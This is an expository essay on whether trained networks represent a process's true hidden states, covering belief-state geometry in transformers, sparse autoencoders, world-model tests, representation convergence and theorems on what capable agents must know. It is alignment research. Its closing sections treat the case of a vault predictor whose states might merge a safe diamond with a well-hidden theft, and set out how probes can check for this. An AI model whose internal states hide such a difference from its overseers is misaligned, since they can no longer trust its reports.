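Suppose a process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next, followed by a 0. An observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. In both cases the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the symbol after that is always 0 in the first case and 0 only a quarter of the time in the second.

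A network that carries a state forward has to represent 01 and 10 differently, or it will predict badly later. The argument is weaker for a transformer, the design behind most language models, because it can reread the earlier tokens at every step. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) therefore examined the internals of some small transformers. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

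Shai and colleagues' first process has three hidden states and three tokens. An ideal observer's belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible histories form a fractal. They fitted a linear formula to turn the 64 numbers in the residual stream into the three probabilities. The formula reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which history, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fractal was not an artifact of the fitting procedure.

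The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) but not those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that don't affect the next token's probabilities. The full pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers.

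This is good evidence that next-token training can produce something close to causal states, at least for processes with three to five hidden states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks. But each distinction between these states affects some later token. If the process also had a hidden lamp that affected no token, the training data would be the same, so training could not teach the network whether the lamp was lit.

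Larger processes have too many combinations of belief states for a network to give each its own direction. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five small processes into a single stream of 432 tokens, without marking which part of a token came from which process. Tracking all combinations jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream, compared with the 135 that a joint representation would have needed.

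Tracking the processes separately loses no information if they are independent given the tokens. To break this independence, the experimenters replaced some tokens with random ones. The transformers still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and used more only later, if at all. With a fifth of the tokens replaced, they stayed near ten dimensions even though using so few made their predictions worse.

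A utility function can depend on correlations between variables, which a network omits if it tracks each variable separately. In the digit machine, an agent might believe that the pair is equally likely to be 11 or 00, or that it is equally likely to be 10 or 01. Separate records of the two digits are the same for both beliefs, because each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But for someone who wants the pair 11, expected utility is higher under the first belief.

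### Do sparse autoencoders find canonical units?

Nobody knows the hidden states in a large language model in advance, so researchers often look for structure with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few features from a long list. If the list were canonical, one could define a utility function on its features.

The evidence so far is against this. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger autoencoders pick up information that smaller ones miss, and that their items often break down into simpler ones. For example, an item for Einstein broke down into items including "scientist" and "Germany". The list of items therefore depends on the size of the autoencoder.

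Sparse autoencoders may also cut a continuous range of belief states into pieces. Researchers usually justify these autoencoders by assuming that a network with enough room would represent concepts in perpendicular directions. Shai and colleagues found perpendicular subspaces for separate processes, but within each subspace similar beliefs lie close together because they lead to similar predictions.

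*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to recombine the items by searching pretrained language models for groups that span a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Such a shape can be an artefact, since items that each cover one part of a single variable can also produce it. The paper tested whether mixtures of the items improved predictions and whether changing the activations had the expected effect, and only one candidate group passed both tests. This result is encouraging for the method, but it falls far short of a list of everything the model distinguishes.

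### Merged states and split states

Predicting valid next tokens is a weak test of whether a network has recovered the states of a process. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

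Their own tests use processes with definite rules about which tokens may come next. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states, and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are valid after only one of them. They applied both tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, where the state is the current intersection and the destination.

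| Routes in the training data | Valid next turns | Intersections recovered by a probe | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first two transformers often merge different states, so a utility function on the true states might fail the factoring test on the transformers' states. The third distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but it splits many of the true states according to how the driver got there. Splitting loses no information that the utility function needs, but the network's states no longer match the canonical ones, and someone who learns a utility function on them could assign two values to the same intersection.

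These faults also affect driving. When the experimenters forced a random detour at 1% of turns, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, while the random-walk model's share stayed at 99%.

The same tests were run on eight language models, using a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

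In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test how a network uses its states when it learns a new task. They randomly assign 0 or 1 to each true state, fine-tune the network on a few examples and check what it predicts for the rest, then repeat this with other assignments. Each assignment is in effect a two-valued utility function on the true states. If the network has learned the states, it should predict the same value for histories that lead to the same state, and often different values for histories that lead to different states.

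One of their processes is movement along five positions in a line, like the five-cell corridor. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for separating different positions. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, all five network designs were worse at separating different boards after learning to predict moves than before training. The transformer's separation score fell from 0.84 to 0.62, while its score for treating identical boards alike stayed at about 0.70.

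Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. In support of this, all the networks were worse at separating boards with the same legal moves than boards with different ones. Networks fine-tuned to draw the board often drew it wrong, but the boards they drew still allowed exactly the right moves. In the five-cell corridor, grouping by legal moves would merge the three middle cells, so someone who values the third cell could not distinguish it from its neighbours. This grouping is the first and coarsest in the series whose limit is the causal states.

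This can be consistent with the belief states that Shai and colleagues found, partly because the two kinds of test measure different things. A linear formula shows that the activations contain some information, whereas fine-tuning shows which information the network relies on when it generalises. For example, a probe could recover the intersection at least 91% of the time from taxi transformers that scored 0.5 or less for compression. Another transformer predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999), but after fine-tuning on forces, its answers fitted a different, nonsensical law of gravity in each of five samples of solar systems.

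*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tries to close this gap by training a transformer to predict its next hidden state as well as the next token. The aim is for the hidden state to be a sufficient statistic for all future tokens.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

If networks with different designs and training learned the same states, one could translate between them without knowing how each was built. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, images and texts are partial views of one underlying reality, which networks represent more similarly as they grow and improve. Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether two networks place the same items close together.

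Later work has weakened the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that deeper or wider networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. When they correct for this by comparing each score with the scores for shuffled items, most of the global convergence disappears. Networks for different kinds of data still match to a significant extent in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the trend for better models to be more alike also appears only on a nearest-neighbour measure.

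Similar representations can have different content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a state in a network is activated by horses and also by cows on dark nights. Correlations can't determine whether the state represents horses and sometimes misrepresents cows as horses, or whether it represents "horse or cow on a dark night".

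Networks may also have similar representations because they learn from the same human data. People write the texts and captions and choose what to photograph, so the networks may be converging on human categories. Shai and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem, because no human wrote their sequences and both transformers and recurrent networks represented the predicted beliefs. But those networks learned from the same small processes, so the results don't show what would happen with different data. Shared human categories help with translating human values into a language model, whatever their source, but they are weaker evidence that an agent with a very different history would have the same categories.

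Even strong convergence would not guarantee that a particular utility function can be translated. Suppose two networks have the same states, except that the second uses a single state for both a safe diamond and a well-hidden theft, and such thefts occur once in 10,000 cases. This difference would hardly change a similarity score averaged over cases, but a utility function that depends on the theft would fail the factoring test on the second network.

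### What competence requires

Another approach is to infer what a network must contain from what it can do. The earlier theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues about agents with many goals applies when the agent sees the full state of a finite environment and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent must also achieve every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

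Their proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose an action leads to a certain state 30% of the time, and the agent has to try it ten times. Its first move commits it either to getting at most k successes or to getting more than k. The chance of at most two successes is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65, so a perfect agent switches bets at k = 3. By watching where the agent switches, an observer can estimate the probability P of the transition, with an error of at most

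√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.075 when P is 0.5 and 0.0047 when P is 0.001. The second bound is almost five times P, so the agent might treat the transition as impossible. If that transition is a house fire, a competent agent could lack the distinction its owner cares about most. The theorem also gives no guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without any knowledge of the probabilities.

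In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

The theorem covers every transition because the agent has to be good at goals that mention every state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers narrower goals, in which an agent that can't see the full state bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose the right bet succeeds 90% of the time after either of two histories, but is "yes" after one and "no" after the other. An agent whose memory merges the two histories wins half its bets on average instead of 90%, a relative loss of 44%. To keep its losses low on such bets, the agent must therefore distinguish the two histories in memory, but it doesn't have to distinguish histories that call for the same bets.

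Nayebi proves that if two agents do well on the same bets and neither remembers more than it needs, their memories are the same up to relabelling. This explains how competence could lead to convergence, but real networks often store more than they need, as the taxi model did when it split intersections.

The bets also have to be fine-grained enough to distinguish different probabilities of the same event. A sailor who bets only at even odds on whether there will be a storm should bet "no" at both a 2% chance and a 30% chance. But with the payoffs used earlier, sailing is worth 5.8 in the first case and −53 in the second. Nayebi shows that probabilities can't in general be recovered from bets at even odds, but can be recovered by comparing the same event with lotteries at many different odds.

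Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent must encode the transition probabilities of states it never sees if the goals refer to the true states, even if every state looks the same. Such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. If the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. An agent that is good at setting the hidden bit to 1 therefore has to know what its actions do to the bit, but one trained on what it can observe does not. A developer could train the first kind of agent in a simulator that records the bit, but in the real world nobody could score its attempts.

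### Checking a valued distinction in a given network

A developer who wants to know whether the SmartVault's predictor distinguishes a safe diamond from a hidden theft should first ask whether the theft affects anything the predictor has learned to predict, and over what range of actions. Baltieri and colleagues point out that a compact state that a network learns from recorded interactions may describe only what happens under the policy that produced those interactions.

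The next step is to collect staged cases in which the footage looks the same but the developer knows where the diamond is, and to train a probe on some of them. If 980 of the 1,000 cases held out for testing are safe, a probe that always answers "safe" is right 98% of the time, so the evaluation should report accuracy on thefts separately. Training one probe on shuffled labels and another on an untrained network shows how much of the accuracy comes from the probing method. The probe should have access to every layer, because in Shai and colleagues' experiments the network's beliefs about the second process were spread over several layers.

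If the probe detects the staged thefts, the activations contain something that correlates with theft in those cases, which might be the theft itself or an unusual movement by the actors who staged it. Testing the probe on new cases where only one of these is present can help tell them apart. The developer can also change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the predictions change as they would for a theft. If they don't, the network may contain the information without using it. Even if they do, fine-tuning may reveal that the network merges thefts with safe cases when it learns a new task, as the Othello networks did with boards. A positive result also gives no evidence that the network values the diamond.

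A negative result is harder to interpret. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly, but its belief states are not a linear function of its activations, so a linear probe would miss them. A more flexible probe might find them, though it might also be computing them itself from the tokens.

The method can be tested on text whose hidden variable is already known. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), one language model writes ordinary text while the experimenters secretly steer it towards one of eight values of such a variable. If a probe finds a planted variable that affects the data about as much as a theft would, but finds no sign of the theft, the network has probably merged the cases with and without a theft. The developer would then need to change the training data or the target, because no translation can recover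 the difference from that network's states.

A probe will probably fail to find a distinction that doesn't affect predictions, unless the distinction appears in the network's input. If a transformer has read that a dying friend asked for lilies, a probe may find "lilies" in its activations even though no later token depends on the flower. The distinction then lasts only as long as that text stays in the context window.
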